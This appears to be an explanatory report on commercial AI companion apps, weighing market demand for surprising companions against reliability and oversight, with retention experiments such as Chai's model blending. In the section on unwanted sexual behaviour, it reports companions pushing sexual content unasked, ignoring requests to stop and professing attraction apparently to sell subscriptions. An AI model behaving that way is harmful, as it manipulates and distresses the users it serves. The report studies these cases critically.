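# Commercial demand for unpredictable AI companions and its tension with reliability

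## What is an AI companion, and in what ways can it be unpredictable?

An AI companion is an AI system that a company offers for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, partner, character or pet. Most are phone chatbots, some are creatures in a game, and a few are robots. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, find three features common to companion apps: the software simulates empathy, it has human traits such as a name and a backstory, and it adapts to the individual user. A companion's persona consists of the stable traits, values and manner that it presents as its own.

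People also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for company. Muldoon and Parke exclude these from their definition because the firms that make them have different financial incentives. A firm that sells only companionship depends on the relationship for its income, which is mostly not true of general assistant providers. Surveys of use seldom separate the two kinds of chatbot.

### The products and how they earn money

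On a single-partner app, the user designs one companion and keeps it. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, ran a scripted test of five popular companion apps in late 2025. Replika, one of the five, allowed each user a single companion, shown as an animated figure in a room the user could furnish. Nomi also started users with one companion but let subscribers create more.

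On character platforms, users write and publish characters for strangers to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Character.AI, reports that the platform has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Linky and HiWaifu, two other apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, run similar marketplaces, and Paradot combines a marketplace with a companion of the user's own.

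Raising games are older than language models. In Bandai's Tamagotchi, which went on sale in 1996, the player feeds and cleans up after a small digital creature, and how it grows up depends on that care. Robot pets such as Sony's robot dog Aibo apply the same idea to a physical robot. Other companion robots don't imitate animals, such as ElliQ, which helps older adults keep up with medication and exercise and reminds them to contact other people. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, counts an average of 50 interactions per user per day, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*.

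Many companion apps are free to start. Muldoon and Parke describe a "freemium" model, in which the company charges for additions such as romantic content or enhanced personality traits. They say that subscriptions bring in most of the revenue and that advertising is not yet a primary source. But advertising was the largest source for at least one large provider's apps. MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the character app Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, disclosed in its listing document that the two apps earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, about 60% from advertising, 35% from subscriptions and 5% from in-app purchases. All five apps in Rauh and colleagues' test also used a virtual currency, and HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

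Costs also give companies a reason to keep a companion fresh. Each reply takes computing time, and this computing made up more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales in every year it reported. Its consumer products, which include a video generator, had a gross margin of only 4.7% in those nine months. Users who chat for free add to these costs and bring in money only when they see advertisements. Companies therefore want these users to come back daily, and they watch day-k retention, the share of new users who use the product on the k-th day after joining.

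### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use vary widely, mostly because the surveys ask about different things. One of the largest surveys, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were most likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

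*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts AI companion users at 27% of adult internet users in the United States. Its definition is broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Among these users, 66% had sought entertainment, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. The survey's directors, Rainie and Husser (2026), questioned 1,000 of them in May 2026. Some 31% called their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of all adult internet users. Only 8% had used Character.AI, compared with 83% for ChatGPT, so much of this companionship probably takes place on general-purpose products. Some 28% had told the chatbot how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality.

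Surveys find lower rates when they ask narrower questions. Axios cites a US and UK survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly talk to a romantic chatbot. Rauh and colleagues cite a count by Perez in which the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025.

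### How a companion produces a reply

A language model, the software inside a companion chatbot, writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the provider normally sets. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose three candidates for the next word have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% when T is 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the leading word to 78% and cuts the last one to 2%. Raising T to 2 cuts the leading word to 47% and raises the last one to 19%. A low temperature gives safe, repetitive text, and a high one gives livelier text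 with more odd turns.

Even a small chance of choosing a less likely token at each step adds up over a whole reply. If the most likely token had a 95% chance of being chosen each time, a 50-token reply would consist entirely of most likely tokens only about 8% of the time. A user who sends the same message twice will rarely get the same answer.

The persona comes from training, instructions and memory. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers using examples of the kind of conversation they want, which sets its general habits. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names M2-her as a dedicated model underlying both Talkie and Xingye, so the characters on the two apps share its habits whatever their names and backstories.

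Instructions then set the individual character. Kieserman and colleagues report that on Character.AI, a creator must provide a name and greeting and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The platform feeds this text to the language model, which plays the character. Kieserman and colleagues caution that this text shows only how creators want a chatbot to behave, and the model may depart from it. In one app that Rauh and colleagues tested, the model mixed first and third person and wrote lines as if it were the user.

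Memory adapts the persona to each user. A typical app stores notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input before it generates each reply. Muldoon and Parke describe the result as a profile that builds up over time and shapes the responses. After a month, the same starting character can respond quite differently to two people.

### Five sources of unpredictability

Users may call a companion unpredictable both when it tells a new joke and when it turns cold overnight. The new joke is surface variation, meaning that what the companion says or does varies while its persona and limits stay the same. Turning cold is persona change, meaning that its traits, values or limits themselves change, whether or not anyone designed the change. Unpredictability has at least five sources, which differ in whether they produce surface variation or persona change.

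Random sampling affects nearly every companion built on a language model. It mostly causes superficial variation, such as different phrasing, another anecdote, or a question instead of a remark. But the program can select any token its settings allow, and an unlikely one can lead to a statement that the persona should never make.

Some characters are erratic because a person wrote them that way. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese fiction whose affection turns possessive and violent. Kieserman and colleagues cite earlier work that found masculine characters on Character.AI, such as the mafia boyfriend, were commonly described as "dominant, cold, high-status, and possessive". An outburst from such a character surprises the user but fits the persona, so it counts as surface variation, whereas the same words would be a failure from a companion that someone set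 up for comfort after a bereavement.

Simulated moods make a companion's replies depend on something the user cannot see. The software can store a hidden value for a trait such as cheerfulness, vary it over time, and add it to the model's instructions. The model can also improvise a bad day without a stored value. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-like design across the five apps they studied. The most common kind, with 61 instances, implied that the character had internal states such as emotions or desires. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. These counts cover only what appears on the screen, so they don't show how much of it comes from a stored mood. Whether stored or improvised, a mood that varies within a familiar range is surface variation.

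A companion's persona can change substantially once it has memory. Some changes are deliberate. Linky, Paradot and Replika all track the relationship in levels, and a higher level can unlock more "intimacy" with the character, while games about raising a character sell its growth as their main attraction. Other changes are drift, meaning changes that nobody chose and that build up over a conversation, through memory or through training. A companion that stores every complaint its user makes about a sister might, after some months, become hostile to the sister without anyone asking for it. Short tests miss this kind of change, and Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that their brief walk-throughs could not show behaviour that emerges over longer use.

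Finally, the provider can change the companion. Muldoon and Parke point out that developers can modify personalities through system updates without the user's consent. When Luka, the company behind Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums about the app posted suicide-prevention information. Luka made that change deliberately, but an update can also shift a persona by accident, since new training meant to improve one habit may disturb others. MiniMax updated M2-her in the last quarter of 2025. Such an update affects all the characters that run on the model at once, including those whose creators have not changed their descriptions.

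### Why predictable does not mean reliable

Predictability has two meanings. Outcome predictability is how well an observer can predict the next response. Distribution predictability is how well the observer knows the range of possible responses and how often each kind occurs. A fair die has poor outcome predictability but perfect distribution predictability. Reliability is a third property, which means doing what is expected and staying within set limits, with a known and acceptable failure rate.

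A small calculation shows how far apart these can lie. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of outcome i. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Take a companion that picks each day from four harmless greetings, all equally likely. Its entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Now take a companion that gives the same pleasant greeting 99% of the time and a cruel one 1% of the time. The pleasant greeting contributes about 0.014 bits and the cruel one about 0.066, for a total of about 0.08 bits.

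| | Four harmless greetings | One pleasant greeting, rarely a cruel one |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 25% each | 99% and 1% |
| Entropy | 2 bits | about 0.08 bits |
| Best guess at the next greeting is right | 25% of the time | 99% of the time |
| Chance of at least one cruel greeting in 30 days | 0% | about 26% |

The second companion is far easier to predict as measured by entropy, but it is less reliable, assuming that its maker has ruled out cruelty. A user greeted daily for a year has about a 97% chance of receiving the cruel greeting at least once, and among a million users it would appear about 10,000 times a day. Entropy does not reflect this because it depends only on the greetings' probabilities, not their content. If the probabilities were swapped, so that the companion was cruel 99% of the time, the entropy would still be 0.08 bits.

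In both cases the observer knows the probabilities exactly, so distribution predictability is perfect, and the observer can judge each companion and reject the second. Real observers must estimate the probabilities from what they have seen or tested, and a persona change can make those estimates outdated. If an update raised the probability of the cruel greeting from 1% to 5%, the best guess would still be right 95% of the time, and a user might need weeks to notice the change.

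Muldoon and Parke cite Namvarpour and colleagues, who identified roughly 800 cases in Google Play reviews where users reported that Replika characters had introduced sexual content unasked and ignored commands to stop. These reports are evidence of a serious fault, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because the reviews don't show how many conversations had no such problem.

Oversight, meaning the testing, monitoring and correction that people use to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable, depends on knowing such rates and on their staying stable long enough to be useful. Makers of companions, however, have a reason to sell surprise. Whether this conflicts with oversight depends on which kind of unpredictability the market rewards. If users mainly want the four greetings, a maker can supply them without giving up reliability. The conflict is much harder to avoid if users want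 a companion whose traits and limits themselves keep changing.

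## Do users want a companion that surprises them?

Users of AI companions often complain about repetition, and many say they enjoy an unexpected joke or opinion. But they tend to react badly when the companion's character changes. These reactions suggest that users want a companion to surprise them in what it says while keeping the same character. The evidence mostly supports this, but it comes largely from devoted users, and some of them also want the character to develop.

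### Why conversations become predictable

With regular use, people come to know both a character's traits and the habits of the model behind it. *When Virtual Characters Surprise*, a short conference paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), starts from the premise that role-play with AI characters often grows predictable and companies then struggle to keep users engaged. It treats surprise as a reaction to something unexpected and argues that it can renew a user's interest.

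To explain which replies cause surprise, the paper uses the interpersonal circumplex, a model from psychology that arranges social behaviour along two dimensions, affiliation (cold to warm) and dominance (submissive to controlling). An affiliative reply might offer comfort, for example, and a dominant one might give an order. In preliminary data from one subreddit (a Reddit forum) about AI characters, both kinds of reply produced surprise, especially when the companion had disclosed little about its personality.

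One possible reason is that a detailed personality tells the user in advance when to expect warmth or bossiness. If so, a companion becomes less surprising as the user gets to know it, which gives its maker a reason to alter the character. But the hypotheses concern what causes surprise, not whether users enjoy it or stay longer, and an order can surprise someone who dislikes receiving it. The same team looked at satisfaction in *Style over Content* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their preliminary analysis of social media posts suggests that a companion's style, meaning how assertive, emotive and imaginative it is, can meet users' needs for both company and enjoyment.

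Interviews give more direct evidence that predictability bothers people. In *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had close relationships with chatbots, recruiting most of them on the social media platform RedNote. Repetitive or templated replies reminded several participants that they were talking to a machine. Constant agreement had a similar effect, and one person compared the chats to looking in a mirror.

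*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interviews with 43 survey responses and 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Two interviewees said OpenAI's GPT-4o suited relationships because it had a humour and spontaneity that its successor, GPT-5, lacked. Some participants described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone, and a companion that disagreed with its user seemed to them to have more of a will of its own.

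By contrast, an experiment with service chatbots found that familiarity raised users' satisfaction but novelty did not (Böhme, Brendel and colleagues, *Want to be surprised?*, 2025). The 139 participants used either a human-like or a non-human-like chatbot, and the more human it seemed, the more familiar and the more novel they found it. People who contact a service desk usually want a problem solved, so this may not apply to companionship.

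### Which surprises people welcome

The clearest account of good and bad surprises comes from fiction writers, not companion users. In *TombWriter*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) gave five experienced writers a story-planning tool for three days and then interviewed them. The writer describes each character's traits and goals, and a language model proposes the character's next action. The writer can accept the action, rerun the simulation, nudge it towards an outcome or write the action by hand.

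All five writers wanted some unpredictability, as long as it fitted their intentions. One gave the example of a "tsundere", a type from Japanese fiction who hides affection behind hostility. This writer would be frustrated if the character suddenly broke down in tears, but would welcome an unexpectedly funny insult. Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that the writers accepted surprises in how a character acts, but not in who the character is. The writers differed in how much surprise they tolerated. One liked to generate a lot of material and throw most of it away, while another specified everything tightly to keep the model from straying.

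The tsundere also shows how hard it is for an outsider to draw this line. A softer side is part of the type, so another writer might have taken the tears as the character finally opening up. Companion users may be less forgiving than writers. A writer can delete a bad turn before it matters, but a user has already received the message, from something they may regard as a partner. Consistency has drawbacks too. Two of the writers found that the model reduced characters to stereotypes of their listed traits, and Andersson and Elmqvist suspect that whatever prevents unwanted surprises may also prevent subtle character development.

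People who role-play with companions make similar distinctions. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 Character.AI descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts, and found demand for both intimate role-play in well-defined scenarios and open-ended fantasy. Some users thought the chatbots escalated sex and violence inappropriately, while many others wanted more. *Minion* (2024), a study of conflicts between users and companions, notes that many people deliberately include provocation or transgression in their role-play. Yet users also say they are hurt by discriminatory remarks, controlling behaviour and dismissive replies to sensitive disclosures.

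Some unwelcome surprises come from faulty memory or vague instructions. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees had given a Character.AI friend an injured leg, and the character later forgot the injury, which spoiled the scene. Another was hurt when her romantic companion chatted happily with a stranger during an imagined date. She had expected loyalty but admitted that her original settings were vague, so the companion may not have changed at all.

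Unwanted sexual behaviour draws the strongest objections. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), the source of the roughly 800 Replika complaints mentioned earlier, reports that some of these users saw the app's affection, combined with its seductive marketing, as a trick to sell premium subscriptions. But sudden affection can be welcome. Lee and colleagues report that some companions began calling the user "wife" or "husband" without warning, and that these users saw this as the start of the relationship. They had usually come to the chatbot for other tasks and got to know it first. In contrast, a chatbot told one of Zhang and Xie's interviewees that it was attracted to him after only a few sentences, and he concluded that the aim was to get him to subscribe.

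### Should a companion grow older?

Users also disagree about whether a companion should visibly change over the years. For *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) recruited 17 companion users on Reddit, of whom 12 described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. The participants kept three-week photo diaries of situations in which they used a companion or could imagine using one. The researchers then used generative AI to add companions to the photos and asked the participants how they would feel if special glasses made the companion appear in their surroundings.

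Some participants wanted the companion to age. One imagined it starting as a teenager, maturing into an adult and then stopping ageing, so that users could see it grow alongside them. Another would accept the death of a companion based on a fictional character if that character died in the plot. Others wanted the companion's face to stay the same. One man said that repeated changes would probably make him lose interest, and another feared that ageing might reduce what he had loved about the AI.

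Two participants wanted both. One hoped his companion would grow older as he did, but expected it to look the same whenever it joined him in a seminar. The other also wanted a companion that aged, but with the same face at work, in education and at play. These wishes are compatible if the companion ages slowly enough to stay recognisable from one day to the next. Six participants were happy for their companion's clothes to vary with the occasion, which is a visual form of surface variation.

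Ageing is also one of the most predictable changes a companion could undergo. The participants who wanted it had a human life or a known story in mind, so they were not asking for unpredictable changes. Unexpected movement was less popular. One woman thought an autonomous companion would be more interactive than a pre-set one, but said she would be scared if it approached her silently, and wanted to hear its footsteps. All these reactions are to an imagined product, and people might feel differently after living with a companion that ages or moves. Experiments with physical robots can partly test this.

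### What happened when providers changed a companion

Providers made most of the changes that users have seen in their companions, and many users experienced them as a loss. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that had taken part in it began replying "let's change the subject".

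*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts written on Replika's Reddit forums in January and February 2023. Software classified about 24 posts a day as positive and 23 as negative before the update, and 60 as positive and 141 as negative afterwards. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems from 4 to 63. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. In 60, users blamed their sadness on changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether.

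By contrast, the share of negative posts fell slightly after Replika introduced a feature called Ask Replika that June. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to identity discontinuity, the feeling that the original companion is gone. They cite earlier research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral traits and personality rather than by memories. In their view, a consistent persona also lets users predict how the companion will react, which helps them trust it and bond with it.

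The withdrawal of GPT-4o produced a similar reaction among users of a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it within days after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% said that they depended on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that switching models was like meeting a new person, and another insisted that a companion called Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

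The mood on the forum that Lee and colleagues studied had been improving before GPT-5 and worsened gradually after its release, so the discontent was more than a brief outburst. But some people preferred the new model, including one who found their companion no longer mindlessly flattering. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also found a large cultural contrast between the reactions of Japanese and English speakers. Some groups quickly expressed loss, while others turned to protest, irony or humour.

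OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the campaign to keep it. The largest group, at 30%, concerned users' experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still running in October. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that the model would survive even if OpenAI stopped running it.

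In China, at least two major platforms removed user-created companions on 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) draws on interviews with more than ten users. Some exported chat histories of over a million characters to rebuild their companions elsewhere. Others said goodbye because they believed a companion would not be the same even with its data and memories intact.

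### Was the change itself the problem?

These episodes don't show how users react to a changed persona alone, because Replika's subscribers also lost a feature they had paid for and ChatGPT's users also lost the ability to choose their model. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Part of the protest would probably have happened after any forced switch, however similar the new model was.

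It is also unclear how much the model's character had changed. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, found that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, users were responding to something else, such as tone or humour, or to the loss of a model they knew. A developer could therefore keep one measured trait constant and users might still see the model as a different companion.

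De Freitas and colleagues separated some of these explanations in two experiments with users of various companion apps. In the first, 320 users imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Mourning averaged 8 on a 100-point scale when the companion stayed the same and 51 when it became cold. An option to return to the old version reduced mourning over the cold companion to 39 but raised mourning over the unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because it made users suspect a hidden difference.

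Coldness is an unpleasant trait, so this result doesn't show that people dislike change as such. The second experiment therefore used improvements, which 302 users rated:

| Imagined update | Sense that the original companion was gone | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Much better understanding of language and emotion | 46 | 21 |
| Able to talk to thousands more users, and in love with over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

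Better understanding greatly strengthened people's sense that the companion was a different one, but increased mourning only a little. Mourning rose far more when the new ability damaged the relationship. This suggests that users will accept some persona change if it leaves the relationship intact, and that most of them want something less strict than "a stable identity".

Neither experiment included a companion that kept its persona while its replies became less predictable. The idea that users want surprise within a stable identity therefore combines two separate findings, that people like some surprises and that they dislike some changes of persona. A direct test would vary the stability of the persona and the predictability of the replies independently, using real companions, and measure how users felt after several weeks. The results make the idea plausible, but they don't show how much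 replies should vary within a stable persona or whether that variation would make up for a persona that never develops.

### Users who want the persona to develop

A minority of users object to fixing the persona at all. Lee and colleagues distinguish people who customise a companion through written instructions from those who prefer to discover its persona. The second group described distinct identities that emerged over months of conversation, and one survey respondent said the companion had an evolving sense of self as complex as any person's. One interviewee encouraged her companion to define his own identity and hesitated to steer him.

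These users want something close to drift, since the persona develops through conversation without anyone specifying it. That is harder to reconcile with oversight than a wish for fresh jokes, because nobody can test a persona before it exists. But even these users often want the change to stop at some point. Several companions went through a series of names, in one case until "he stabilized as his own self". Another interviewee saved her companion's statement of who he was, in case she needed to remind him of it later.

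Users also seem to care about what caused a change. Participants generally saw updates as something a company did to their companion, not as the companion's own development. A user might welcome a new opinion that grew out of shared conversations but resent the same opinion if it appeared overnight with a new model. The distinction is less clear technically than it feels to users, because the company also designs the memory and training that let a persona emerge.

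### What devoted users can't tell us

People who join companion forums are unlikely to be typical users. Lai studied posts from only 381 accounts, about four per account. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users on Reddit who felt closer to their companion than to a close human friend, and 72% paid for monthly subscriptions. The participants in the two experiments were less committed. Most of those in the first had no subscription but still reacted strongly to a cold companion, which suggests that enthusiasts are not the only users who dislike such changes.

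Selection bias could also hide demand for surprise. Someone who finds a companion dull after three days will probably delete the app without posting about it, so forums contain few of the people whom more variety might have kept. Interview questions can introduce bias too. Zhang and Xie steered their discussions towards moments of uncertainty, discomfort or confusion, so they were more likely to hear about bad surprises than good ones. They cite a theory that uncertainty can make human relationships more exciting and attractive. Their participants responded to uncertainty by looking for explanations, avoiding certain topics or disengaging, although some came to accept it as part of the relationship.

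Users' stated preferences may also differ from what they do, and companies' decisions give some evidence about their behaviour. Less than two months after changing Replika, its owner let users who had joined before February 2023 return to the earlier version. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it. In both cases customers pushed the company towards stability, although OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o again, which shows that such pressure has limits.

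Retention data can supplement users' accounts, but they need careful reading too. The people Lee and colleagues studied rarely ended their relationships after a disruptive update. They wrote new instructions, changed how they talked to the companion or moved it to another platform. In a company's retention figures, those who stayed on the platform would look the same as satisfied customers, even while they were working to undo the change.

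## Does unpredictability keep users coming back?

Companies judge most changes to a companion by whether users return, so their retention data should show whether unpredictability helps. The closest thing to a test comes from Chai Research, which runs the character app Chai. New users whose replies each came from a randomly chosen model returned more often than users who had a single small model. Users' enjoyment of surprise could explain this, but so could several other factors, and no published trial seems to have varied unpredictability alone.

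### How companies measure retention

For a group G of new users, day-k retention is

R(k) = S(k) / |G|

where |G| is the number of people in the group and S(k) is the number who use the product on day k. Someone who skips day 19 and comes back on day 20 still counts for day 20.

To compare two versions of a product, a company assigns new users at random to a test group and a control group and divides one retention rate by the other:

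q(k) = R_test(k) / R_control(k)

Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and 800 people in the control group and 1,040 in the test group use the app on day 20. Retention is 8% in the control group and 10.4% in the test group, so the retention ratio is 1.3. A company would normally report this as a 30% improvement, although the extra users make up only 2.4% of the test group. A holiday or a burst of publicity affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio.

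### The Blending experiment

In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that a few small language models could replace a large one. They used three models already suited to chat: Pygmalion and one of Chai's own, with 6 billion parameters each, and Vicuna, with 13 billion. Parameters are a model's weights, and their number roughly indicates its size and running cost.

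When a user sends a message, the program picks one of the three models, each with a probability of one third. That model reads the conversation so far, including replies that the other two wrote, and writes the next reply. The program then draws again for the following turn. The user sees one character throughout. For any given conversation, the probability of a particular reply is therefore the average of the probabilities that the three models give it:

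P(reply) = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃) / 3

Separate groups of new users received one of the three models, the blend, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues followed them for 30 days and measured retention and engagement (time spent on the app). On day 20, each small model had lower engagement than GPT-3.5, but the blend had the highest of all. The blend also had the highest retention. Because only one small model runs at each turn, the blend needed about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation.

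The experiment has real strengths as evidence about unpredictability. Users did not choose their group, they used an ordinary commercial product for weeks, and the researchers also tested each component separately. Blending also adds uncertainty in a way that we can bound. Given the same conversation so far,

H_blend = H_average + I

where H_average is the mean entropy of the three models' replies, and I is the amount of information a reply gives about which model wrote it. I can't be negative, so the blend is at least as unpredictable as its components are on average. It also can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per reply, which is less than the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely greetings. If the three models wrote so similarly that nobody could tell them apart, blending would add no uncertainty at all.

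Most of this variation is probably superficial, since the character's description stays the same whichever model is writing. But each model has its own habits, so a character might seem warmer in one reply than in the next. Lu and colleagues did not measure how consistent the characters were.

### Other reasons why blending might work

This experiment changed diversity, quality and randomness at the same time. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, described the method in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. He said that if one model is smart and another is funny, the company can send half the requests to each and give the user an experience that is both smart and funny. That is an argument for combining qualities, and it would apply equally if the models took turns in a fixed order.

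Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They think each model picks up some of the others' strengths because its input includes the others' replies, so the blend combines the best of all three. A user could enjoy the blend's replies without being surprised by them.

Blending may also simply reduce repetition. A language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns, so one that writes every reply can keep repeating its own phrases, and a second model may break the pattern. According to AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences*, the text-adventure service's Dynamic Small option switches randomly between models to reduce repetition and the loss of quality that comes from using one model throughout. Companion users also complain about templated replies in interviews, but people who dislike repetition do not necessarily want a companion they can't predict.

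The win over GPT-3.5 is even weaker evidence. The three small models were trained further on conversations, and a filter removed their less engaging replies. The paper describes no such preparation for GPT-3.5. The two systems may also have differed in speed, and in earlier work on the same app, an extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

Chai's later plans suggest that the company did not value randomness for its own sake. In a white paper, Chai Research (2024) proposed a controller that would pick the most suitable model for each conversation, much as a video site recommends videos. Lu and colleagues also suggested using a trained classifier to choose between models, instead of giving each model equal odds. Both ideas would make the choice of model less random. In a 2025 press release, reposted as 680 The Fan's *CHAI*, the company announced a move from blending to a single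 model with 32 billion parameters, trained for social interaction. It may have had other reasons for the move, such as simpler engineering, but giving up random switching would have been strange if that were the main thing keeping users.

### Inconsistencies in the Blending paper

The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. The description of the method gives at least 10,000 users per group, but a figure caption gives 5,000. The main text discusses results for day 20, while the same caption refers to day 30.

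The fitted curves are a bigger problem. Lu and colleagues model the retention ratio as

ln q(k) = Δζ + Δβ ln k

where Δζ describes the test group's initial advantage over the control group and Δβ describes how that advantage changes with time. With Pygmalion as the control, they report a Δζ of 0.2 and a Δβ of 0.5 for the blend. On day 20 this gives ln q = 0.2 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.7, so the ratio is about 5.5. If 8% of Pygmalion's users came back that day, 44% of the blend's users would have done so. On its website, Chai Research describes its blending research as showing a 30% improvement in retention, which is a ratio of 1.3. The corresponding coefficients for engagement, read the same way with time in days, would make the blend nearly 3,000 times as engaging as Pygmalion on day 20.

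The figures for Vicuna don't fit either. Its Δζ is −0.4 and its Δβ is 0.9, so it starts well behind the blend but loses users more slowly. Setting the two curves equal gives ln k = 1.5, so Vicuna catches up between days 4 and 5, whereas the paper's estimate is about a year. A scale error in both printed coefficients might explain the ratio of 5.5, but it would not change the day the curves cross.

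The ranking on day 20 may still be right, since it does not depend on the fitted curves. But the experiment doesn't show how much blending helps, or whether it helps in the long run. Lu and colleagues report that Vicuna's retention declined more slowly than the blend's, so a single model that users could get to know might eventually have kept more of them.

### Choosing replies that make people return

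Chai had already tried to raise retention by selecting better replies, a method Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and a second program, called a reward model, scored each one by how users were likely to react to it. The user saw only the highest-scoring reply. Chai trained the reward model on users' behaviour, so the company did not have to pay people to label conversations.

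In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the reward model with a control group that had none. Each version predicted a different reaction:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of replies users regenerated | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
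| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first version lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. The margins of error on retention were about ±4.5 points, so the second and third versions may not differ, but both clearly had higher retention than the first. In all three groups, the advantage over the control group grew during the month, which suggests that more than first-day curiosity was involved.

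These versions made the chatbot less likely to send replies that users would reject, though none was designed to make it more or less surprising. In a further experiment with star ratings, conversations grew about 10% longer when the reward model was trained to avoid replies with one or two stars out of four. When it was trained to seek only four-star replies, they grew by about 1%, within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding poor replies mattered more than finding excellent ones. A company acting on that conclusion would mainly try to remove bad surprises. However, the star-rating experiment measured conversation length, which the 30-day test had shown to be a poor guide to retention.

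Chai later cut the time it took to test a model from 30 days, which Beauchamp told Latent Space was "insanely slow", to about three hours. Developers submit a model, the app serves it to 5,000 users, and the users' ratings determine its rank. Chai was evaluating 20 to 50 models a day this way.

A three-hour test favours models that people like immediately. It can't show whether users tire of a companion after three weeks, or whether its persona drifts. Quick measures can also mislead. In the 2023 results, a company that chose by conversation length would have picked the reward model with the smallest gain in retention. Ratings may be a better guide than length, but only longer tests can establish that.

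### Evidence that consistency also helps

Some companies have made their companions more consistent and seen use rise as well. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind user-created characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a randomised seven-day test. Seven of the eight versions tested improved engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in the average share of days on which people engaged and up to 19.4% in the amount of engagement among those who engaged at all.

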